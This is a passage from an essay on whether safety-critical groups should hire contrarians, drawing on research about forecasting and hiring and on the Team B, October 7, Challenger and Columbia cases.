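This suggests that some capable people with different ideas never apply to a group with a dominant leader, which fits the attraction stage of Schneider's model. However, the newcomers were not necessarily contrarians, and they entered a field without having to work in the dead scientist's laboratory.

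In *Don't follow the leader*, Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023) studied physicists who established themselves without the help of superstars. They used about 250,000 abstracts from the journals of the American Physical Society and defined superstars as the 303 authors, out of some 292,000, with the strongest citation records. They measured innovation by counting the pairs of terms that a paper was the first to bring together. They compared two groups of young physicists. "Early collaborators" wrote at least half the papers of their first five years with a superstar. "Early innovators" neither worked with superstars nor cited them, and scored in the top tenth for innovation over the same period.

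The collaborators published more and received more citations per paper. When Kelty and colleagues excluded papers written with superstars, the innovators published more than the collaborators and received about as many citations per paper. The innovators also had higher innovation scores throughout their careers, with or without those papers.

This comparison is less favourable to independent thinkers than it looks. Kelty and colleagues picked the innovators for their high innovation scores but picked the collaborators on other grounds, so a later gap in innovation is hardly surprising. Excluding papers written with superstars may also remove the collaborators' best work but none of the innovators' collaborations. The superstars scored about ten times as high for innovation as other authors, partly because they published more papers. "Independent" here means having no visible connection to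 a superstar, so a physicist who agrees with every prevailing view could meet the definition.

The study suggests that a young researcher's record may owe a great deal to a famous co-author, so a hiring panel comparing an unconventional candidate with a well-connected one should ask what each has done alone.

### Seven celebrated teams

Some people look for lessons in famous research groups instead of famous individuals. One review examined seven:

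- the RAND Corporation, which shaped American nuclear strategy
- the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems
- Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which developed much of modern personal computing
- Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented
- Skunk Works, which built secret aircraft for Lockheed
- the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos
- the partnership of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky

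The reviewer found that these groups recruited exceptionally able people, gave them a clear purpose and a good deal of freedom, and often criticised ideas harshly while respecting the people who had them. When colleagues at PARC disagreed, the manager Bob Taylor pushed them to argue until each could state the other's position to the other's satisfaction.

The reviewer chose the groups because they were famous for their results, and did not compare them with laboratories that failed. Many forgotten laboratories may also have had brilliant staff, a grand purpose and fierce arguments. The accounts of the seven groups come mostly from admirers and former members, who may remember the arguments more fondly than those who lost them do. The groups also differed in structure, as PARC and the Santa Fe Institute had little hierarchy, while Los Alamos and Skunk Works had fixed teams with clear chains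 of command.

Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado's 2009 analysis of three decades of research on innovation in working teams avoids the bias of studying only famous groups. Differences in job-related knowledge and skills correlated modestly with team innovation (0.24, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.44). The correlations were 0.49 for a shared vision and 0.48 for communication with people outside the team. Disagreement about the task had a correlation of 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. A contrarian would probably weaken a shared vision by rejecting the team's aims, but not necessarily by rejecting only its methods.

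Most of the seven groups could also tell whether their work had succeeded, for example by seeing whether an aircraft flew. RAND's advice on avoiding nuclear war is closer to the work of a safety-critical group, but nobody could test whether that advice was right, so the reviewer could judge only how much influence it had.

PARC is a particularly awkward example for anyone who wants to hire contrarians. Applicants gave a talk to the whole team, which then had to agree almost unanimously before making an offer. This may help explain why its members could attack one another's ideas without falling out. But it would also let a few offended listeners keep out someone like the geologist.

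## Telling a good contrarian from a bad one before hiring

A panel interviewing the geologist can't know whether he is right about the rock, but it can check how good his judgement has been on questions that have since been answered. Forecasting researchers have studied such records for decades. Their results are a reason not to choose a contrarian for one bold prediction that came true, though that is the most natural way to choose one.

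### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, and the experts gave each a probability. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts did little better than they would have by giving all three outcomes the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends.

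The experts' accuracy depended much more on how they thought than on their political opinions. Tetlock used a questionnaire to separate "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily qualify them. The foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own fields, perhaps because they knew enough to build an elaborate case for whatever their theory implied.

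Tetlock's result about hedgehogs gives the panel no reason to prefer a conventional candidate over a contrarian, because either can be a hedgehog. The geologist, who traces dam failures to the rock, sounds like one, but a colleague who traces every failure to cracks in the concrete is one too, and nobody would call her a contrarian. The result is a reason to ask every finalist what their favourite theory fails to explain.

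### Bold predictions that come true

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises the reasoning. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who use all the available information seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to whatever they have just noticed predict them often, so they correctly predict more of those that happen.

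In a made-up example, three people each forecast the height of the year's worst flood on 1,000 rivers. The heights are scaled to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Anything above +2 counts as extreme, so about 23 of the floods will be extreme.

The careful forecaster and the overreactor see the same early reading for each river, and the error in these readings has a standard deviation of 1. A very high reading is probably high partly because of error, so the best forecast is half the reading. The careful forecaster predicts that half, while the overreactor forecasts the full reading. The better-informed forecaster has an instrument with half as much error and correctly forecasts four fifths of each reading.

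| | Careful | Overreacting | Better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts above +2 | 2 | 79 | 13 |
| Those that came true | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The overreactor correctly predicted 14 of the 23 extreme floods, more than anyone else, but had the worst record overall. A panel that counted only famous successes would hire him. If it also counted his failures, it would find that less than 20% of his extreme forecasts came true, compared with about 70% of the better-informed forecaster's. She is the better contrarian to hire because she departs from the usual forecast only when she has information that supports doing so.

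Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst who correctly called the largest number of unusual events (six) was the least accurate overall. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to predict a rise in inflation, after visiting a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

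Denrell goes further and says that successful bold predictions give no information about a forecaster's competence. That is too strong as a general rule, because the better-informed forecaster in the example also makes more successful bold predictions than the careful one. It may be close to true for inflation, where most analysts see the same figures and few have private knowledge. But a geologist who has examined rock that his colleagues ignored might have such knowledge.

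Even a group that cares more about avoiding disasters than about average accuracy doesn't need the overreactor. If a missed flood does far more harm than a needless evacuation, his 65 false alarms might be worth accepting, but the group can get the same warnings from the careful forecaster. She halves the same readings, so the floods she puts above +1 are exactly the ones he puts above +2. The group can keep her more accurate forecasts and order an evacuation at a lower number.

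Hiring panels can easily misjudge contrarians because people remember disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that if people judge forecasters only on catastrophes that happened, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. Panels should therefore require a candidate who says he warned about a famous dam collapse to list the other dams he warned about.

Agreement with the majority isn't proof of skill either. *Competitive dynamics in forecasting the interaction of skill and uncertainty* explains that weak analysts have a reason to copy the consensus, which may well be more accurate than any forecast they could make themselves. A conventional candidate may owe her good record to copying the consensus, in which case she would be little help when it was wrong.

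### Confidence and knowledge

Some contrarians are confident because they overestimate how much they know. In *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (2022), Nicholas Light and colleagues asked American adults about seven subjects, including genetically modified food, vaccination and evolution. On most of these subjects, the more strongly people opposed the scientific consensus, the better they thought they understood the subject and the worse they did on a test of general science. The pattern was weaker on politically polarised subjects such as climate change. In a further study, participants could bet on scoring above average, and opponents of the consensus were more willing to bet but earned less.

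This may not apply to trained researchers. Many of the members of the public who opposed the consensus knew little science, whereas a hiring panel normally meets only candidates who would easily pass the test of scientific knowledge. Duesberg, for example, would have done very well on a test about viruses. The public also dissented on questions with a great deal of evidence, while specialists in rare failures may disagree because there is little evidence. Supporters of the consensus can be highly confident too. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* reports that people with extreme attitudes are confident that they understand science, whether or not they do.

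Duesberg and Pauling show that expertise doesn't prevent overconfidence, so the panel can't assume that a candidate with a doctorate is free of it. The panel can at least test what candidates know instead of inferring it from how sure they sound.

### Measuring calibration

Forecasting researchers usually score probabilities with the Brier score. For each prediction, they take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. They average the squares, and lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Of the two researchers who each declared fifty dams sound with 90% confidence, the one who was right about 45 would score 0.09 and the one who was right about 30 would score 0.33.

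Calibration improves a little with training. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a course in probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour. Over the four years, their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. Differences between people were larger than the effect of training. The project's most accurate volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, continued to do well on new questions. Over more than 400 questions, their average Brier scores were 25% to 70% better than those of various competitors, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

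But a good record of forecasting world politics doesn't guarantee good judgement about a new technology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists to forecast threats to humanity and nearer-term events, including progress in AI. When it scored the nearer-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%.

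Anyone who in 2022 thought a gold medal likely would have been a contrarian in both groups, and right. A panel would still need to see that person's other forecasts, since someone who overreacts would have got this one right too. The institute found practically no relation between participants' accuracy on the nearer questions and how likely they thought human extinction was. Short-term scores can show whether to trust a candidate's confidence on similar questions, but they couldn't settle the dispute over extinction, and that sort of dispute divides a safety-critical group.

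### Which hiring methods predict performance

Research on hiring in general measures how well candidates' test results predict their job performance. For years the standard estimates came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that hiring methods still predict performance, but considerably less well than researchers had thought.

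Researchers overestimated how well hiring tests predict job performance because they adjusted the correlations upwards too much. If an employer hires only people who did well on a test, their scores will be similar, and the correlation between score and performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. The adjustment corrects for this, but about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had nearly always chosen in some other way, so little adjustment was needed. Some researchers think that Sackett and colleagues now adjust too little, especially for tests of general mental ability.

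The table gives some of the revised correlations from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column is calculated from these correlations, assuming that scores and performance are both normally distributed.

| What the employer measures | Correlation with job performance | Above-average scorers who perform above average |
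|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 53% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |
| Openness to experience | 0.06 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers against a guide. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation, and interviewers may favor candidates who agree with them. Structure therefore seems particularly useful when a candidate rejects the panel's premises, although this is a guess. How well interviews predict job performance also varies a good deal between workplaces. In about nine settings in ten, the correlation between interview scores and job performance is above 0.18 for structured interviews, but only above roughly zero for unstructured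 ones.

Even with the best single method, the panel will be wrong about more than a third of the candidates it scores above average. Combining methods helps. When Sackett and colleagues tried combinations of up to five common predictors, the average correlation with job performance was 0.47.

These figures are for overall performance in all kinds of jobs, mostly as rated by supervisors. A supervisor who believes in the cracking model might give the geologist a poor rating for the objections he was hired to make. The table doesn't show how well any method predicts who will find a group's mistakes.

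Personality is not a reliable way to tell them apart either. In 1998 the psychologist Gregory Feist combined studies of creative people and found that more creative scientists tended to be more open to experience, self-confident, dominant and hostile than less creative ones, and less conventional. Openness is therefore somewhat linked to scientific creativity, even though it barely predicts overall performance. But most of this research compared people after they had succeeded, and success may make a scientist more arrogant. The experiments on disagreeableness found that disagreeable people were not generally more original. A panel that selected for arrogance because of Feist's results would be relying on a weak correlation, and would probably hire someone who causes the most harmful kinds of conflict.

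### How reviewers treat novelty

Research groups also judge candidates by their plans, and experienced reviewers tend to mark unusual plans down. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) report on a grant competition they ran at a leading research university. They assigned evaluators to proposals at random, so reviewers couldn't choose the ones they liked. Across 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

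Evaluators may have been wrong to give novel proposals low scores, or they may have been sensible, since unusual ideas fail more often. Boudreau and colleagues measured evaluators' opinions of proposals, and we can't tell whether those opinions were right if nobody carries out the proposals. Published papers offer a partial check. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers were more likely to become highly cited, and according to the World Economic Forum (2016), these papers were also less likely to appear in high-impact journals. This suggests that reviewers undervalue at least some novel work, though citations don't show that a paper was correct.

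If the dam team asked both finalists for a research plan, the acoustician might therefore lose marks because using microphones is unfamiliar, and the geologist might lose marks for small faults that only another geologist would spot. The panel could score originality and soundness separately and have reviewers name a specific flaw for any low soundness mark. Nobody has tested whether this would lead to better hires.

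### Two proposals for judging contrarians

Two well-known essays on how to judge unorthodox thinkers give nearly opposite advice. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI alignment field, proposed judging contrarians by their answers to questions that are already settled. The test is meant to separate two groups that are hard to tell apart. He suspected that some people are drawn to contrarian views in general, so that someone who believes explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. Others reach an unpopular conclusion because they examined the arguments well, and the same habit should make them right about other disputes.

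Yudkowsky suggested polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of controversial claims, including a few whose answers he considered certain. He was certain that there is no God, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, and that philosophical zombies, beings physically identical to us but without consciousness, are impossible. The people who got those few right would serve as a guide to the other claims. If they were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, for example, he would take another look at it.

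This idea is attractive because it doesn't require a long record of forecasts. Suppose half of a group's contrarian applicants are good thinkers who get each test question right 80% of the time, and the other half are guessing and get each one right 50% of the time. An applicant who gets three independent questions right has about an 80% chance of being a good thinker. But Yudkowsky acknowledged that his three questions resemble one another. If they are so similar that anyone who gets one right gets them all right, the chance falls to about 62%.

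Choosing the questions is harder. Many physicists reject the many-worlds interpretation, so an employer who treated it as settled would partly be selecting for agreement with Yudkowsky. Adding questions from other subjects would broaden the test, but he conceded that it would also make an error in the answer key more likely. Commenters objected that publishing the questions invites people to give the approved answers, which is a serious flaw in a hiring test. Yudkowsky hadn't heard of anyone running such a survey, and he preferred to examine the arguments directly where possible.

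The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took the other side in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), recommending that people accept a thinker for one excellent idea instead of rejecting them for one terrible one. Alyssa Vance called this positive selection in *Negative and Positive Selection*. Alexander imagined a box that prints scientific hypotheses, half of them false and the other half true and as important as relativity. It would be the most valuable object in the world, and he guessed that it still would be if only one hypothesis in a hundred were true. He compared original thinkers to this box. Newton worked out gravity and also looked for codes in the Bible, and Alexander thinks the same sensitivity to hidden patterns produced both. Physicists could use Newton's theory of gravity and ignore the codes.

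Alexander's examples pose a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal. The biologist Lynn Margulis was right that parts of our cells descend from bacteria, but she also doubted that HIV causes AIDS and believed in a conspiracy behind the September 11 attacks, so a test built on settled questions would have rejected her. But Alexander picked these examples because they are striking, so they can't show how common such cases are.

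His argument depends on testing being easy and accurate. He says that having original ideas is much harder than judging them, and the box is very useful where that is true. Suppose a test passes every true idea and 5% of false ones. If half of the ideas are true, 95% of those that pass will be true. If only one in a hundred is true, about 17% of those that pass will be true, and the group will have run about a hundred tests for each true idea it finds. A laboratory can run a second test on the few ideas that pass, but a team can't do that if its real test is whether a dam fails in thirty years.

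Alexander recognised part of this problem. He wrote that someone's 99 stupid ideas should make readers more suspicious of the hundredth, and that exploring ideas is a different job from promoting correct opinions. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, replied that she had often used his argument and had come to regret it. She wrote that communities need to know whose reasoning is reliable to establish which claims others can safely build on. She added that a manipulative thinker can disrupt people's thinking for a long time, even when they only want new ideas from him. Alexander mostly agreed. He said he had been thinking of books, and that people are worse at filtering out bad ideas when they meet a charismatic person face to face.

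Hiring someone is much more like meeting them than reading their book, because an employee talks to junior colleagues every day and may vote on the final report. A commenter on *Negative and Positive Selection* similarly argued that an insubordinate data-entry clerk disrupts an organisation more than a brilliant one helps it.

Alexander's and Yudkowsky's proposals suit different jobs in a safety-critical group. Alexander's is a sensible way to choose someone who will suggest ways a dam might fail, because colleagues can discard the bad suggestions. Yudkowsky aims to find people whose conclusions deserve trust even when no one can check them. That is the right aim when choosing who decides what inspectors rely on, but his test is unproven, and a scored record of predictions would be better evidence than three answers about metaphysics and physics. The danger is hiring someone by Alexander's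 standard and then, because they already work there, letting them decide what inspectors rely on. A group could instead pay for someone's ideas without giving them that authority, for example through a short contract, an arrangement the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford used.

### What an employer could test

A panel could start by asking both finalists for predictions with probabilities. There is direct evidence that people who score well on such predictions continue to forecast well. Suppose each finalist makes 20 predictions with 90% confidence, and the panel accepts anyone who gets at least 17 right. It would wrongly reject 13% of well-calibrated candidates. It would accept only 2% of candidates who are right 60% of the time, but 41% of those who are right 80% of the time. Twenty predictions can therefore expose badly overconfident candidates but would miss many who are moderately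 overconfident.

The most useful predictions are those on which the contrarian and the group disagree. Suppose the geologist gives a 70% chance to each of ten claims about what drills will bring up from different sites, and the team gives each of them 20%. If the claims are independent and seven prove true, the result favours his estimates by about 340 to 1. If only two prove true, it favours the team's by about 200 to 1. By comparison, ten uneventful years at ten dams shifted the odds by a factor of only 2.5. We would still be inferring, however, that someone who is right about drill samples will also be right about which dams will fail.

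Candidates could also show when they have changed their minds. In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, forecasters who revised their estimates often and in small steps were more accurate than those who made rare, large changes. This is direct evidence about dated forecasts. An interview answer about a change of mind is much weaker evidence, since anyone can prepare a story that makes them sound modest, and a candidate may have moved towards the employer's opinion just before applying. A panel would do better to ask for published corrections, abandoned projects or old predictions, and the evidence that prompted each change. Refine, a 2022 programme for people with unusual approaches to AI alignment, selected applicants partly for personal traits, which are harder to check than documents.

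Paid work trials have some direct support, because work samples predict performance in many jobs. However, the estimated correlation has fallen from 0.54 to 0.33, and the evidence comes mainly from short standardised tasks, not weeks of work in an office. For a safety-critical group, the obvious task is to review a report in which the panel has planted several errors, one of which follows from a premise the whole team shares. The panel could count the real errors each finalist finds and the false ones each reports. It is again an inference that these counts predict who will find errors nobody planted. Groups should pay applicants for their time and keep the task short, or they will mostly get people who can afford to leave their present jobs.

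Finally, the panel could ask the geologist and a believer in the cracking model each to write the best case for it. Colleagues would then guess who wrote which. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test like this for political opinions in 2011. There is no direct evidence that passing it predicts good research, but it resembles a job knowledge test, which does predict performance, and it would catch the kind of opponent Light and colleagues described, who feels well informed and isn't. An eloquent candidate might still pass without taking the majority's case seriously. The conventional finalist should have to write the geologist's case as well, because a reviewer who can't explain why anyone worries about the rock is unlikely to notice when the rock matters.

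## Dissent in high-hazard organisations and AI companies

In 1976 the US government brought outside experts into a safety-critical assessment because they disagreed with the people already doing it. This is the closest historical test of recruiting contrarians, the step the dam team is considering, although the experts stayed only a few months and worked separately from the regular staff.

### Team B

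Every year the US intelligence agencies sent the president an estimate of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. By the mid-1970s a board of outside advisers to the president thought these estimates were too complacent, and the agencies' record partly supported this view. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, recounts in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that in 1964 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the Soviets had 1,371. The air force had dissented because it thought the forecast was too low, but its own forecast was only 600 to 900.

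The board proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data to see whether they would reach different conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the idea in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. Of the three outside teams, two studied missile accuracy and air defence. The third, usually the one meant by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives and was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

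Team B's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the team's members came from analysts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They were asked to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested. Pipes opened the team's first meeting by handing out a letter from an advisory board member on the purpose of the exercise (CIA, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives*, 1976). The team then had twelve weeks, which it admitted was too short.

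Team B mainly criticised the estimators for "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators supposed that the Soviets built missiles mainly to deter an attack. Team B thought the estimators relied too much on satellite photographs and other technical data, and too little on what Soviet leaders and officers wrote. It concluded that the Soviets wanted superiority in every branch of the military and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the Soviet threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

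Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate were wrong. For example, the team expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It overestimated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles and predicted a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It had no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound, but considered the lack of evidence ominous. The team also denied that economic problems were limiting the Soviet build-up, although Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending. Garthoff is not neutral, since he had helped to write earlier estimates, but the figures strongly support his judgement.

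The record on Soviet intentions is more mixed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains a Pentagon contractor's interviews with former Soviet officers and officials. They said that their leaders considered nuclear war catastrophic and that a 1968 defence ministry study had found it unwinnable even if the Soviets struck first. That contradicts Team B's most alarming claim. But the interviewees also said, as Team B had, that the Soviets had sought numerical superiority in missiles and had kept open the option of striking first if an American attack seemed imminent. Team B was wrong about the motive, which the interviewees described largely as fear that the Americans were preparing to attack. Former officials may, however, remember their own side as more peaceful than it was.

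Team B therefore identified a real fault in the estimates, but the picture it offered instead was also mistaken. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a paper in the CIA's files, comes to a similar view. It says the charge that the intelligence agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet aims is far too simplistic, but agrees that they put too little effort into understanding how the Soviets thought.

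### Choosing critics for their conclusions

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). It supported the idea of outside criticism but concluded that the choice of members had predetermined Team B's findings. It thought better of the two technical teams, which exchanged ideas with the agencies' analysts and made a constructive contribution. There was little such exchange on Soviet objectives. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents, and someone leaked the dispute to the press.

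The comparison with the technical teams is useful because the same sponsors ran all three teams at the same time. But it can't show that the choice of members made the difference, because a dispute about missile accuracy is also much easier to settle than one about what Soviet leaders wanted.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection, arguing that it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with past estimates because the purpose was to find out why those estimates had gone wrong. Senator Malcolm Wallop added that the agencies had confined dissent to little footnotes for years, and that nobody could judge the quality of the two sides' work without asking which was right, a question the committee had declined to ask. Senator Gary Hart disagreed and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

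Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, replied that he had chosen the members himself, with the director's approval, and had never met anyone on the advisory board before he joined. The senators had found that board members took an active part in the selection. Pipes also argued that Team B strengthened people inside the agencies who already shared its doubts, and that agency analysts afterwards stopped mirror-imaging. Garthoff thinks the direct effect on the estimates was small. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of Team B's report with an approving introduction, but left out the sentence about choosing members for their sombre views.

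That sentence affects how much readers should trust the result. Suppose a panel of committed pessimists has a 95% chance of reporting that the agencies underestimated the threat if they did, and an 80% chance if they did not. A reader who began at 50% should move only to 54% after such a report. If a panel of mixed opinions had an 80% chance of reporting it when true and a 20% chance when false, its report should move the same reader to 80%. Moynihan was right that committed critics can find good arguments, and readers can assess each one, but the critics' overall conclusion is very weak evidence.

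Caspar Weinberger, who became secretary of defense in 1981, later defended pessimism by saying that people in his business should always assume the worst because they can't risk being wrong (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1993). This is often sensible for dams, because a needless repair mostly wastes money. In an arms race, however, each side reacts to the other. The Soviet interviewees said they had built more missiles because they thought the United States was trying to stay ahead, so an American overestimate could have helped produce the danger it described. A group needs to know who will respond to a contrarian's false alarms before deciding that the alarms are harmless.

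Garthoff suggested a "more imaginative and far-seeing" Team C. In 1986, ten years after Team B suggested that a crucial confrontation might be coming, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed deep cuts in nuclear weapons, which neither the official estimators nor their critics had expected. Team B's sponsors had recruited contrarians who all disagreed in the direction the sponsors already favoured.

### Israel's office for disagreement

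After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973, Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate set up a permanent devil's advocate office. The directorate had been convinced that Egypt would not go to war without better long-range aircraft. The office was called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". In 2007 Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described it as a group of experienced officers who could send their papers straight to the country's main decision-makers.

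On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the unit's head had warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. He wrote papers on 21 and 26 September that went to senior military and political decision-makers. He also spoke at an annual assessment meeting and, the next day, at a discussion attended by the head of military intelligence. Most of his colleagues believed that Hamas wanted quiet, but he argued that it had reasons to act soon, including progress towards an agreement between Israel and Saudi Arabia.

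This account relies on a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had strong reason to stress his foresight. Others could check the dates of his papers, but the warning, as he describes it, did not specify the day or the plan of attack. CTC Sentinel (2024) cautions that systematic studies of the failure are scarce and that many of the facts may stay secret for decades.

The office had the features people usually recommend: experienced staff, permission to disagree and access to the top. Its challenges may have carried less weight because its job was to object. Suppose such an office challenges 50 assessments a year, whatever its staff believe, and two of those assessments are wrong. A minister who knows this should give the next challenge a 4% chance of being right. If the staff challenged only the assessments they believed were wrong, and chose five that included the same two,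 the chance would be 40%. The experiments on devil's advocates also suggest that people engage less with someone whose role is to object. This officer seems to have believed what he wrote, but his readers may not have known that.

He was not the only person to raise the alarm. The Institute for Defense Analyses reports that numerous junior analysts and border sentries gave warnings on multiple occasions, and that their superiors ignored them. Several explanations are compatible with this:

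- Lawfare suggests that senior officers took Hamas's training as a sign of what it wanted to do, and did not believe it was able to do it.
- The Cipher Brief points to a lack of respect for women and junior staff, and to a habit of passing on single reports without combining them into a persuasive assessment.
- Jones and Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, argue that the agencies deferred to the mistaken assumptions of the prime minister's office.

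Dozens of intelligence reservists have since complained that the directorate still stifles dissenting views, according to Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*. None of these accounts suggests that Israel needed to recruit more dissenters.

### Challenger and Columbia

The best-documented cases of unheeded dissent come from the US space agency, NASA. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers conferred privately,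 and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the advice over the protests of two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

Boisjoly and Thompson were ordinary specialists with conventional views about rockets, much more like the dam team's courteous senior engineer than its geologist. They lost the argument partly because they presented their evidence badly. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, and some of that damage had occurred in warm weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at every flight and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference,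 the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. Anyone in the meeting could have calculated this from records that NASA and Thiokol already had.

The opposition of Thiokol's engineers also never reached the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

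Seventeen years later NASA made a similar mistake over a longer period. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Accident investigators later counted three separate requests from engineers for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers turned down or cancelled them because foam had struck shuttles before without disaster. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email arguing that the decision was wrong and bordered on irresponsible, but he never sent it to the managers. *Columbia* broke up during re-entry sixteen days after launch, again killing seven people.

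The investigators noticed that managers had reversed the burden of proof by expecting engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe rather than that it was safe. Managers had also refused the photographs that were the engineers' best way to show this. A contrarian in a safety-critical group can easily end up in the engineers' position, especially when the group controls the data or equipment needed to test an objection.

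### From an objection to a decision

These cases suggest that a group can fail because nobody sees the mistake, because the objection never reaches the people who decide, or because they hear it and carry on. Treating these as successive steps gives a rough formula:

chance of correcting a mistake = chance that someone sees it × chance that the objection reaches the deciders × chance that they act on it

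Suppose a group like NASA in 1986 has chances of 90%, 20% and 50% at the three steps, and so corrects 9% of its mistakes. Hiring a contrarian who makes sure that someone always sees the problem raises this to 10%, whereas a procedure that gets 60% of objections to the decision-makers raises it to 27%. A friendly, open group in which everyone shares the same wrong premise might have chances of 10%, 80% and 50%, and so correct 4% of its mistakes. A perfect procedure for passing on objections would raise this to 5%, but a recruit who raised the first chance to 50% would bring it to 20%. The same hire could therefore be nearly useless in one group and valuable in another. The formula leaves out false alarms, which a group would also hear more often.

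A group can find out whether it lacks dissenters or fails to pass on their objections by checking whether anyone objected before its past mistakes. If someone usually did, it should fix how objections reach decision-makers before it recruits contrarians. Memories are unreliable after a disaster, so it should look for dated emails and minutes.

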